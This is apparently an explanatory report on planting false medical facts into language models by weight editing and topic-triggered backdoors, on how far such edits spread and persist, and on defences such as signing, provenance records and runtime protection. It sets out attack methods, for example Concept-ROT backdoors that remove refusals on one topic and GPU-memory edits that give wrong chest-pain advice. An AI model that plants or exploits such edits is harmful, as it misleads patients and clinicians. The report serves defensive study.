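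This result shows that the edits did not damage the model's general command of language, but a single false fact would be very unlikely to change perplexity noticeably. Suppose the test text has 100,000 tokens and an edit makes five of them a thousand times less likely. The average log probability falls by 5 × 6.9 / 100,000, or about 0.00035, and perplexity rises from 7.82 to 7.823, which still rounds to 7.82. An edit could also damage dozens of neighbouring medical facts without visibly affecting perplexity.

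### What the exam result shows

Han and colleagues also used questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). They removed questions that needed calculation and wrote 1,048 false statements related to the rest. Llama-3-8B then answered the questions with and without the edits, always choosing its most probable next token so that random variation could not explain any differences. Its answers differed in 36.0% of cases.

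The 36.0% counts every answer that changed, whether or not it became wrong. The original model must have got some questions wrong, and an edit could change a wrong answer to a right one or to a different wrong one. For example, if 22% of all answers went from right to wrong, 8% from wrong to right and 6% from one wrong answer to another, 36% would have changed but accuracy would have fallen by only 14 percentage points. Han and colleagues do not give the accuracy before or after the edits, so 36.0% is only an upper limit on the share of all answers that went from right to wrong.

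The test also lacks a control. Planting true or irrelevant statements in the same way would have shown how many answers change just from editing the layer. Without that comparison, the test can't separate the effect of the false facts from side effects of the edit in the 36.0% of answers that changed. The other 64.0% stayed the same even though the false statements were written to be relevant to these questions.

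Han and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled set of facts may not represent the complexity of real medical information, and that their results might not apply to models with more than 10 billion weights. They also say that nobody has extensively tested their proposed defences, such as hashes and update records, in practice.

### EditRisk-Bench, and how far a planted fact spreads

Mao and colleagues published EditRisk-Bench in May 2026 to measure how malicious edits affect a model's reasoning. It combines 6,863 items from existing datasets, mostly on misinformation, with smaller groups on social bias and unsafe behaviour. Very few items are medical, since medicine shares a group of 100 specialist items with chemistry, biology, geology and physics.

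The table gives their results for the two main weight-editing methods on questions that need a single fact. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the planted answer before and after editing.

| Model | Method | Direct questions | Related questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 21.97% → 99.11% | 22.14% → 58.40% | 41.72% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 21.97% → 72.06% | 22.14% → 38.72% | 36.81% |
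| Mistral-7B | ROME | 24.39% → 87.23% | 25.54% → 53.87% | 50.34% |
| Mistral-7B | MEMIT | 24.39% → 89.56% | 25.54% → 55.99% | 43.84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 21.21% → 99.35% | 21.91% → 55.97% | 41.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 21.21% → 99.31% | 21.91% → 56.19% | 42.33% |

When asked directly about a planted fact, the edited models usually gave the planted answer. They used the fact in only 39% to 58% of related questions, and the unedited models already matched the planted answer in more than a fifth of those questions. KN, a published method that adjusts individual neurons, did not work and slightly lowered the rate of planted answers on all three models.

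Planted facts had much less effect on questions that combine several facts. After an edit about beta blockers, for example, such a question might ask for the usual starting dose of the first-choice drug for high blood pressure. The model would have to recall the planted fact and then a true one. On general-knowledge questions of this type, ROME raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed from the planted fact only slightly, from 15.62% to 20.96%, even though the model recalled the planted facts themselves in 100% of cases. The increases for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were under three percentage points. The scoring was also generous, since a model needed a matching answer to only one of several wordings of a question. A planted maximum dose would therefore be much less likely to affect a treatment plan that depends on it only indirectly.

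Planted facts seem to affect more of a model's answers when they are plausible. When the planted fact was a real change in the world, such as a new office-holder, Llama-3-8B gave the matching answer to 45.61% of multi-step questions. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept believable updates more readily. They may be right, but easier questions could explain part of the difference from the set of invented facts, because 76% of the questions about real changes needed only two steps, compared with 38% in the invented set. They also found that errors about common knowledge were easier to plant than errors about specialist subjects, although both succeeded at high rates.

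### Would anyone notice the side effects?

Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits are stealthy because they barely change general test scores. They made five successive ROME edits to Llama-3-8B and averaged the results. The model's score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on yes-or-no questions, from 33.0% to 31.9% on general-knowledge questions, and from 85.2% to 83.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its score on school mathematics problems stayed at 99.6%, but that figure is hard to trust because the newer Llama-3.1-8B scored only 77.9% on such problems in Chen and colleagues' tests.

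Yet in the same study, ROME edits to Llama-3-8B preserved only 41.72% of the answers they should have left unchanged. The two results are compatible if the damage is concentrated near the edited fact. General tests cover a wide range of knowledge, so few of their questions are closely related to that fact. The locality questions, which test whether other answers stay the same, are probably much closer to it, since the single-step misinformation items draw on RippleEdits, a dataset designed to study how edits affect connected facts. The algebra of ROME's rank-one update also predicts that most of the leakage will occur near the edited fact.

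An edit is hard to notice with a standard exam but much easier with questions about the affected drug. If only 42% of nearby answers stay the same, and each changes independently of the others, the chance that three nearby answers all stay the same is about 7%. But, as with PoisonGPT, the tester has to know what to ask. Without a clean copy of the model for comparison, the tester sees only some wrong answers, which unedited models also produce.

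The 42% figure is only limited reassurance for defenders, because locality varies widely between studies and single edits did far less damage in Xia and colleagues' medical tests. The figure is also an average over many edits, whereas an attacker needs only one and can discard attempts that cause obvious damage.

### False answers that appear only under certain conditions

The edits described so far are always active, so anyone who asks the right question can see the false answer. With a backdoor, the model gives the false answer only when the input contains a trigger. In outline, the editor uses the same kind of update, but the key $k$ represents the trigger instead of the subject of a planted fact, such as insulin. Inputs without the trigger overlap little with that key, so they receive little of the correction and the model answers normally.

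Mao and colleagues cite BadEdit as an early method that installs such backdoors while preserving the model's performance. They cite DualEdit as a later method that overcomes a model's tendency to revert to refusing. The trigger in these attacks is usually a particular word or phrase.

Concept-ROT, a method built on ROME, can use a whole topic as the trigger for a backdoor. Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) used 50 prompts on a topic to find a direction in the model's internal activity that represents it. The more a new prompt's activity points in that direction, the higher its "concept score". The editor can rescale the inserted key to set how closely a prompt must match the topic to trigger the backdoor. In one test, models answered "No." and stopped whenever a question concerned the chosen topic, such as computer science or chemistry. In another, the edited model answered harmful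 requests that it would normally refuse, but mostly only those about computer science. Removing refusals took as few as five examples, or about 100 tokens, whereas an earlier backdoor made by fine-tuning used around 100 million tokens.

The method used by Grimes and colleagues suggests that a model could be right about a drug in general but wrong about it only in, for example, questions about newborns, although they did not plant false facts or test a medical topic. Such a trigger would be harder to find by searching for suspicious phrases, because it has no fixed phrase. But a tester could set it off by accident by asking ordinary questions about newborns, which is very unlikely with a secret code word.

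Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing. They say that triggers based on abstract concepts or conversational context defeat traditional detection in large language models. A hospital that tests a model only with standard questions could therefore miss a backdoor even if it asks about the affected drug.

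### Larger models and longer reasoning

Han and colleagues and Mao and colleagues edited weights only in models that had eight billion or fewer. Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length, but put the false facts in the prompt. GPT-4 repeated single planted facts in 93% to 94% of cases. With the best prompting method, it gave answers that matched the planted facts on 69.49% of multi-step questions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 70.08%. These results show that stronger models readily use false information in their input, but not how editing their weights would affect their answers.

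The best evidence on a larger model suggests that direct edits remain shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, accept 24 false facts, none about clinical treatment. One, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, is similar in form to a false dose. They tried a persuasive system prompt, direct edits with AlphaEdit, and further training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the false fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

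The researchers then gave the models tasks that depended indirectly on the false fact, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models trained on documents usually applied the fact, except when it was absurd. The AlphaEdit models often picked up one aspect of it but didn't use it consistently. This weakens Han and colleagues' claim that an edited fact enters the model's wider knowledge. It also reverses their ranking of editing above training, probably because a model learns far more from thousands of varied documents than from one repeated statement. The comparison put AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, though, because the researchers had to break each fact's several paragraphs of background into many single-sentence edits.

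Slocum and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would help a model reject a false fact. They trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on documents supporting six false facts, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens with instructions to look for contradictions. The extra reasoning made almost no difference. One response cited the common advice of 350°F and compared both temperatures, but still gave 450°F as the answer. In their other tests, facts that contradicted basic science were easier to dislodge. A false but believable dose may therefore survive scrutiny better than a claim that insulin treats low blood sugar, though nobody appears to have tested this in medicine.

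There also appears to be no published test of whether longer reasoning weakens a false medical fact edited directly into a model's weights. The shallow results with AlphaEdit give some reason to expect that it would, but the results with Qwen3-32B mean this shouldn't be assumed.

### A false answer does not always lead to a false decision

Clinicians often ask a model for a summary or a recommendation instead of a single fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied how false facts planted by training affect decisions based on those facts. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities.

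When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. But the share of games that ended with the false capital was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than for models trained on true statements. Training on false statements also caused other mistakes. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, although its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule that combines them can pick a third city. A clinical system that combines several answers into a recommendation might similarly produce an error that looks unrelated to the planted fact.

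The reverse also happened in a version with 500 false statements per country. The smallest model switched from a correct choice to the false one in 63 games, and 26 of those involved facts it still got right when asked directly. A correct answer to a direct question is therefore weaker evidence of a clean model than it seems.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on real Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Afterward, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 gave the posts' figure of 183. An auditor who searched a model's output for one known false number could miss answers that contain the same false claim with a different number.

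### Whether a correct document overrides the planted fact

Many clinical products retrieve guidelines before answering, so it matters whether a correct guideline can override a false fact planted in the model's weights. No published experiment appears to have tested this with an edited medical model. Han and colleagues discussed retrieval as a possible protection but did not test it, and Mao and colleagues did not give their models access to outside documents.

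Indirect evidence gives moderate support to the idea that a correct guideline in the prompt might override a planted fact. IKE, which puts a new fact into the prompt without changing the model's weights, raised Llama-3-8B's rate of planted answers from 21.97% to 60.33%, so text in the input can often override what a model has learned. However, an edit may make the false answer more dominant than ordinary knowledge, and Zeng and colleagues found that even unedited models do not always apply a new guideline fully. Han and colleagues add that the documents a system retrieves can vary with the wording of the question, so protection might be inconsistent.

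### How long a planted fact lasts

Han and colleagues tested whether a false fact persists within a conversation. They asked edited models an unrelated question partway through and repeated the original prompt at the end, and the models still gave the false fact. This is expected, because a conversation does not change the weights. Whether an edit survives later fine-tuning matters more, because hospitals and vendors often adapt models supplied by others.

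*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 254 combinations of models, editing methods and types of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data did not target the edited facts. The table shows some of the results for general-knowledge questions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original ones unchanged.

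| Model and edits | Edit success before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 MEMIT edits | 99.07% | 88.79% | 97.95% |
| GPT-2 XL, 100 MEMIT edits | 80.00% | 58.37% | 81.16% |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 MEMIT edits | 86.03% | 76.30% | 22.67% |
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but how much depended heavily on the model. Full fine-tuning left almost all the edits in GPT-J intact but removed most of those in Llama-2. Fine-tuning a suspect model therefore may not remove the edits, and an edit to a base model may not reach every product built on it.

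Cheng and colleagues made at least 100 edits at a time and did not test ROME. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, made single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on four kinds of task. The model generally lost edited facts more easily than facts from its original training, about 80% of which survived throughout. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern on the one task they tested. But when they fine-tuned only the last layers of GPT-2 XL, well after the edited layer, the edited facts lasted as well as the original ones.

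Neither study used medical facts or medical fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang also removed any training text related to the edited facts. Real medical training data would probably mention the correct dose of a common drug many times, which might erase a false dose faster than these experiments suggest. The data would contradict a false fact about a rare drug less often.

Retraining a model on the truth may not fully repair it. Tian and Rizoiu took a model trained on data in which false capitals had replaced the true ones, and retrained it until it preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the guessing game, it was still correct only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. These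 results come from a few runs with one small model. The falsehoods also came from training, and a single edited fact may be easier to repair. Anyone who retrains a model to remove a false dose should also test the recommendations that depend on it.

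## Verifying a model file before it is installed

Any edit to a model's saved weights changes the checkpoint file, so a file check can detect the edit without the tester having to guess which fact an attacker chose, as they would when testing the model with questions. The difficulty is mostly in getting a trustworthy reference for the correct file to compare against.

### How a hash and a signature work

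A hash function converts a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same value, and changing one bit of a 12-gigabyte checkpoint gives a value that looks unrelated. Comparing hashes can therefore show that two files differ, but not where or by how much. A malicious edit to a drug dose and a harmless re-save in a newer file format both produce a mismatch.

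To check a download, a hospital computes the file's hash and compares it with the one the publisher announced. If the hash is 256 bits long, an attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ guesses to find an edited file that matches it. Older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 are weaker, because researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash. A dishonest supplier could use such a pair to get a clean file approved and then deliver the other one. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cybersecurity agencies, recommends recording the name of the hash function beside the hash and using a function approved by an authority such as NIST, the US standards institute.

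A matching hash proves only that the hospital's file is the same as the one used to compute the published hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the model, an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature reduces this problem by tying the hash to a key. The signer keeps a private key and gives everyone a matching public key. RSA, a long-established method, is easy to show with small numbers. Let the public key be $n = 33$ and $e = 3$, and the private key $d = 7$. If the hash is $h = 4$, the signer computes

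$$s = h^d \bmod n = 4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature $s$:

$$s^e \bmod n = 16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

The result equals the hash, so the signature matches the file. If somebody edits the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Signing the edited file would require the private key, which anyone could work out in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, and real programs also pad the hash before signing it.

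A model is usually a folder, not a single file. Qwen-7B, for example, stores its weights in eight files, alongside settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder:

1. The signing program computes a hash for every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
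3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result in a separate file, leaving the model itself untouched.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature with the public key, hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest.

If all of these steps succeed, the holder of that key signed exactly those files. The model may still be bad, because an employee could plant the false insulin fact before signing and the file would still pass. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company that sent out malware under its own valid signature.

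The recipient also has to specify whose signature to expect. The fake "EleuterAI" account behind PoisonGPT could have signed its edited model with its own key, and the signature would have been valid. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models to check that the signing identity is a specific IBM email address.

### The safeguards Han and colleagues proposed

Han and colleagues suggested comparing a hash of the weights, or of a subset of them, with a hash from the official model hub. They expected this to need a dedicated tracking system and to be a challenge for regulators. Hashing only a subset is risky because their attack on GPT-J changed a single matrix, so a hash of any other part of the model would still have matched. It also saves little time, since hashing all of GPT-J takes about 12 seconds at a gigabyte per second.

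They also proposed an immutable history, in which every fine-tuning or update adds a record that nobody, including an attacker, can alter later. A fine-tuner could still enter a false record.

Their other two proposals concern the model's answers. One is "contracts" that would set conditions for accepting an update, such as passing automated medical tests. The other would require a certain number of users with clinical backgrounds to verify the model's quality. These checks could catch an error in a file that the publisher itself signed, which a hash cannot do. But a panel of clinicians could easily approve a model without asking about the one drug it gives wrong answers about.

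When Han and colleagues wrote their paper, these safeguards had not been tested on a large scale. Software companies have since built working versions of the first two for AI models in general. No published trial yet appears to have measured how often any of the four catches an edited medical model.

### What publishers sign today

The most developed system comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 and published the signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), that June. In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (July 2026), project lead Mihai Maruseac said version 1.1 was out, 1.2 would follow soon and version 2 was in planning. The listing for *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, still labels it "Alpha", and IBM calls signing an experimental feature that may change in incompatible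 ways.

Signers can use ordinary keys and certificates, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to guard a long-lived private key. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a signing key. It also records each signing in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log can reveal when a rogue insider signs something, but only if someone is watching it.

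Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried a version that needs no effort from the author. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the site signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity, checks the signature and shows the result to visitors. Maruseac still listed wider adoption by model hubs, frameworks such as PyTorch and download tools such as Ollama as part of the remaining work. Nobody appears to have published what share of open models are signed, or what share of users check the signatures.

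An NGC signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy of a model, because the key belongs to NVIDIA. One of NVIDIA's examples is Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a "Signed" badge. The badge doesn't show that the copy matches what Meta released. A hospital could check that only with a hash or signature from Meta.

### Build records and bills of materials

A signature on a finished model doesn't show a hospital how the model was built, but two other kinds of record can. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an issue by ralphbean on the signing project's GitHub page, explains how they fit together. A provenance record in the SLSA format (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) describes how the model was built. A bill of materials lists what went into it, including base models, datasets and software. Developers can write both as in-toto statements, the same format as the OMS signature.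 In-toto is a general format for signed claims about files, each identified by its hash.

Two formats dominate for bills of materials, and both now cover AI models.

| Format | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| CycloneDX | Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) contains version 1.7, adopted in December 2025. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* promised version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December |
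| SPDX | SPDX (2026) issued a release candidate of version 3.1 in January, for testing only. Its news up to September announces no final release |

More than 300 tools work with CycloneDX, but that figure covers all kinds of software. For AI, Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, describe practical use as still at an early stage and find no broad agreement on what a bill of materials must contain. The G7 group's list from May 2026 has about 50 voluntary fields, including the model's hash, its lineage and the signature of whoever wrote the document. Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum, and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended to fill in consistently.

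Two months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers all software, including AI systems. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the guidance raises the number of basic fields from seven to 17, with additions that include hashes and signatures. The guidance creates no legal requirement of its own, though other rules may require a manufacturer to keep similar records.

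The hash and the lineage are the most important fields for detecting edits. Names help much less, because different organisations reuse and shorten them. The lineage is likely to have gaps, since the largest commercial developers often treat it as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record these gaps as "known unknowns" instead of leaving the field out. A hospital can then take the gaps into account, for example by testing a model of unknown origin more heavily.

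### One model through four steps

Suppose a vendor builds a clinical assistant from an open model with eight billion weights, which takes up about 16 gigabytes. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Step | What happens to the files | Hash afterwards | Signed record that keeps the chain unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Nothing, if the copy is good | 7c1e | The publisher's signature on 7c1e |
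| Medical fine-tuning | Training changes most of the weights | b209 | The fine-tuner's statement that 7c1e became b209, with hashes of the training data and program, and the settings |
| Compression | Rounding from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight shrinks the model to about 4 gigabytes | 41fa | The converter's statement that b209 became 41fa, with the tool, its version and the settings |
| Packaging | The vendor adds software, a system prompt and settings | e86d | The vendor's statement that e86d contains 41fa, with a hash for everything else inside |

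Downloading the file should not change its hash, but every later step produces a new one, so the hospital cannot check the finished file directly against the publisher's hash. It has to start from the finished file's hash, e86d, and work backwards, confirming that the input hash in each record matches the output hash in the record before it.

If a contractor plants a false dose in the fine-tuned model before compression, the file's hash changes from b209 to 9d55. The converter's record will then list 9d55 as the input, and the mismatch will be visible because no fine-tuner vouched for that hash. This works only if the converter hashes the file it received. If it copies b209 from the earlier paperwork instead, the records will match, and the converter will sign a model that contains the edit.

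The compression record is easier to confirm than the fine-tuning record. Anyone with the fine-tuned model can repeat the compression with the same tool and settings and should normally get the same file. This check is worth doing even when the original model is clean, because the compressed version can still be attacked. Sharif, who proposes signing both full-size and compressed weights, cites a 2025 result in which attacks on compressed models succeeded 88.7% of the time while the models passed standard security checks. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences this causes build up over a training run. Anyone checking the fine-tuning record therefore mostly has to trust the fine-tuner.

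LoRA makes the fine-tuner's step easier to audit. The fine-tuner can save the added matrices separately, so the base model's files keep their original hashes and only the added file needs explaining. Many developers merge the matrices into the base model before compression, which removes this advantage. A hospital could ask for the separate file.

Existing formats can record most of this chain, though sometimes awkwardly. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* advises developers to record fine-tuning, compression and format conversion in a "pedigree" that lists a model's ancestors. In the guide's example of a model derived from Meta's Llama 3.2, the ancestor's entry has a name and a repository address but no version or hash, so an auditor could not tell from it exactly which files the developer started from.

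An OMS signature file can currently hold only one claim, so a long chain of claims would need tens of signature files for a few weight files. Version 2 should put all the claims into one file, including claims such as "model B is a compressed version of model A". One early proposal gives each signed claim its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. Sharif's proposal, which is one person's draft and not a standard, has each record refer to the one before, so that a gap in the middle would show.

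### Where the chain breaks

A hospital needs a trustworthy copy of the publisher's public key to verify a model's signature. If it downloads the key together with the model, it may get an attacker's key. NVIDIA instructs users to download its certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace both the certificate and the models, although a hospital that had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the mismatch.

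An attacker who steals a private key can sign an edited model that passes every check. Sigstore's short-lived certificates make this harder, but they move the risk to the signer's account. On a site that signs uploads automatically, anyone who takes over a medical developer's account can upload an altered model and receive a valid signature in the developer's name. The public log would record the signature, but a developer who never checks it would not find out.

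Signing also does not help if someone has already changed the model. Google (2025) says the guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the systems used for training. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint from which training then restarted. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so its signature would cover anything an insider had changed during those stages. Signing each checkpoint as the training program saves it would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because an insider who controls the training program controls what it signs.

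If the base model is unsigned, the fine-tuner can sign everything from its own download onwards, but it can't prove that the download was clean. It can at least record the hash of the file it received and compare it with the hashes of copies that other people obtained at other times or from other places. Matching hashes would make a targeted replacement unlikely, but they wouldn't reveal an edit in the publisher's official release, because every copy would contain it.

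A model file can be changed after it has been verified. Maruseac says some users verify a model once after downloading it, move it to storage that nobody can overwrite and trust it from then on. This is reasonable if the storage really can't be changed and the server can't load models from anywhere else. On an ordinary hospital server, an administrator could replace the file after the check. Google recommends verifying a model when it is uploaded to a hub, when it is deployed and before any further training. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually verify the signature each time they load a model and stop if verification fails, which would also protect users who never run a check themselves. File checks can't detect changes made in memory after loading, so those need other protection, such as hardware attestation.

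The program that checks the model can also fail. Sigstore's *Releases* notes that version 1.0.1 of the signing software fixed a serious bug in the command-line tool. When verification failed, the tool also reported that it had passed and returned the code for success, so an automated installation would have accepted a tampered model. A hospital can test for this by changing one byte in a spare copy of the model and checking that its system does not install it.

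### Testing ancestry when the records are missing

A hospital may receive a model without usable records, or with records it doubts. Researchers have developed tests that use a model's behaviour to estimate whether it was derived from another model.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether one model was fine-tuned from another. Fine-tuning usually makes only limited changes, so the new model still gives many of the same outputs as its parent. No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because heavy fine-tuning lowers agreement and unrelated models also agree on easy questions. The test therefore sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the supposed parent and several unrelated models, and checks whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models.

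Suppose the suspect gives the same output as the supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and as the closest unrelated model on 480. If the two models were equally similar to the suspect, the chance of a gap this large would be less than one in a billion under a standard test of two proportions. A gap of 20 prompts could easily be luck. Each additional unrelated model adds another chance of a misleading result, so the method corrects for the number of comparisons. If the unrelated models are all old or weak, almost any modern model could look like a parent.

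Such a test could show that a medical model that a vendor presents as its own is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, or that it does not come from the model named in the contract. The test needs only a modest number of prompts and no access to the weights, so a hospital could try it on a hosted service. A system prompt or retrieved documents would make the comparison less reliable, however. High agreement between two models does not by itself show which came first, or whether both were derived from a third.

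An ancestry test, which checks whether one model was derived from another, is a poor detector of edits. PoisonGPT was derived from GPT-J and differed from it by one planted fact, so the test would have confirmed its origin with great confidence and missed the edit. The result would still have been useful to an investigator who had only the edited file and didn't know its origin, because it would have identified the public model to download as a reference copy.

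## Protecting the model while it runs

A hospital can verify every file of a model and still get answers from altered weights. To run the model, the server copies the weights from disk into main memory and then into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the calculation. That copy may stay in use for weeks, and every answer comes from it. Changing the copy does not change the file on disk, its hash or its signature.

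The security company Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" in a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The gap extends to everything else in the server's memory, including the system prompt and any LoRA matrices the vendor keeps separate from the base model.

### The chest-pain demonstration

Eclypsium published its report on October 29, 2026. Garland (2026) reports in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that NVIDIA, which made the hardware, was a partner in the demonstration. In one scenario, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the attack takes less than a minute and users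 see no sign of it.

The attacker first needs a good deal of access. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, names two possible starting points, the data processing unit (DPU) and the baseboard management controller (BMC). The DPU is a network card with its own processor, and the BMC is a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets staff manage the server remotely. Certain protective settings must also be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and rewrite code and data in the server's memory.

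A data centre employee, a vendor's support engineer or an intruder on the management network might be able to reach either component, but a patient or a ward nurse could not. Both components run their own software, so security programs on the server's operating system may not detect what happens there. An attacker may not need to tamper with either one. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers.

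Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and CISA. The chest-pain answer is good evidence that someone with this access can change clinical advice, but a single answer can't show how reliably the method inserts a chosen fact or how many other answers it affects.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route. Eclypsium says the protections work only if the operator configures and uses them properly. Both can be true, and the important question for a hospital is how often the protections are off. Later attacks on GPUs showed that at least one of them is often off by default.

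### An edit made by a software library

Stealthium, another security company, made a ROME edit directly in GPU memory. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) built a small transformer that could answer a handful of questions and loaded it from a checkpoint. They ran the same command with the same question twice and got answers with different meanings, although the checkpoint had not changed. The answers differed because the program had imported a malicious library that applied the edit once the model was ready to answer questions.

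Ordinary security software watches for programs that open files, start other programs or contact the internet, and this edit did none of these things. On the server, it looked like normal use of the model plus some extra requests for the GPU to do calculations. Stealthium's sensor links each GPU request to the line of code that issued it, so an analyst can see when a library that should have no need to access the weights has accessed them. The company is also developing a way to detect the weight changes themselves.

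The test model was far smaller than any clinical system, but the rank-one update works the same way at any size. The detection result is harder to generalise because Stojaczyk and Tinoco wrote the attack that their sensor caught. Catching it is little evidence of how often the sensor would miss a different attack or raise an alarm over a legitimate change, such as merging LoRA matrices at start-up.

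Criminals have already used software libraries to get into AI systems. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite two cases from 2026 in which attackers added credential-stealing code to popular Python packages, LiteLLM in March and lightning in April. Because these packages run inside many model servers, the malicious code could have altered model weights instead.

Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Eclypsium sells a platform for checking AI hardware and its built-in software, and Stealthium sells the sensor.

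### Random damage is different from a planted fact

Some attacks change weights without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in closely packed rows. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charge in the next row and flip a bit there, an effect called Rowhammer. This means one program can alter another program's data.

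Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate GPU with its own memory, an NVIDIA A6000. They assumed that attacker and victim shared the GPU and that its error correction was off. They found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested. They then attacked five image-recognition models, making 50 attempts per model over about 30 minutes. In the worst case, a single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of the most accurate model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.02%.

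The number format explains why one bit can do so much. These models stored each weight in 16 bits, as

$$x = \pm\, 2^{E-15}\left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

where $E$ is a five-bit exponent and $m$ a ten-bit fraction. Flipping the highest bit of $E$ from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps everything around it. Flipping the lowest bit of $m$ changes the same weight by less than 0.00001. The experiment matched this arithmetic: the two flips that hit the exponent ruined every model, while two that hit the fraction changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

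A clinical model with this kind of damage would probably produce nonsense, and staff would stop using it. An attacker could not plant a false dose the way a rank-one edit does by flipping eight bits in fixed places, because a rank-one edit makes small, coordinated changes across a whole matrix. However, Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that used bit flips to install backdoors, so the two kinds of attack overlap somewhat.

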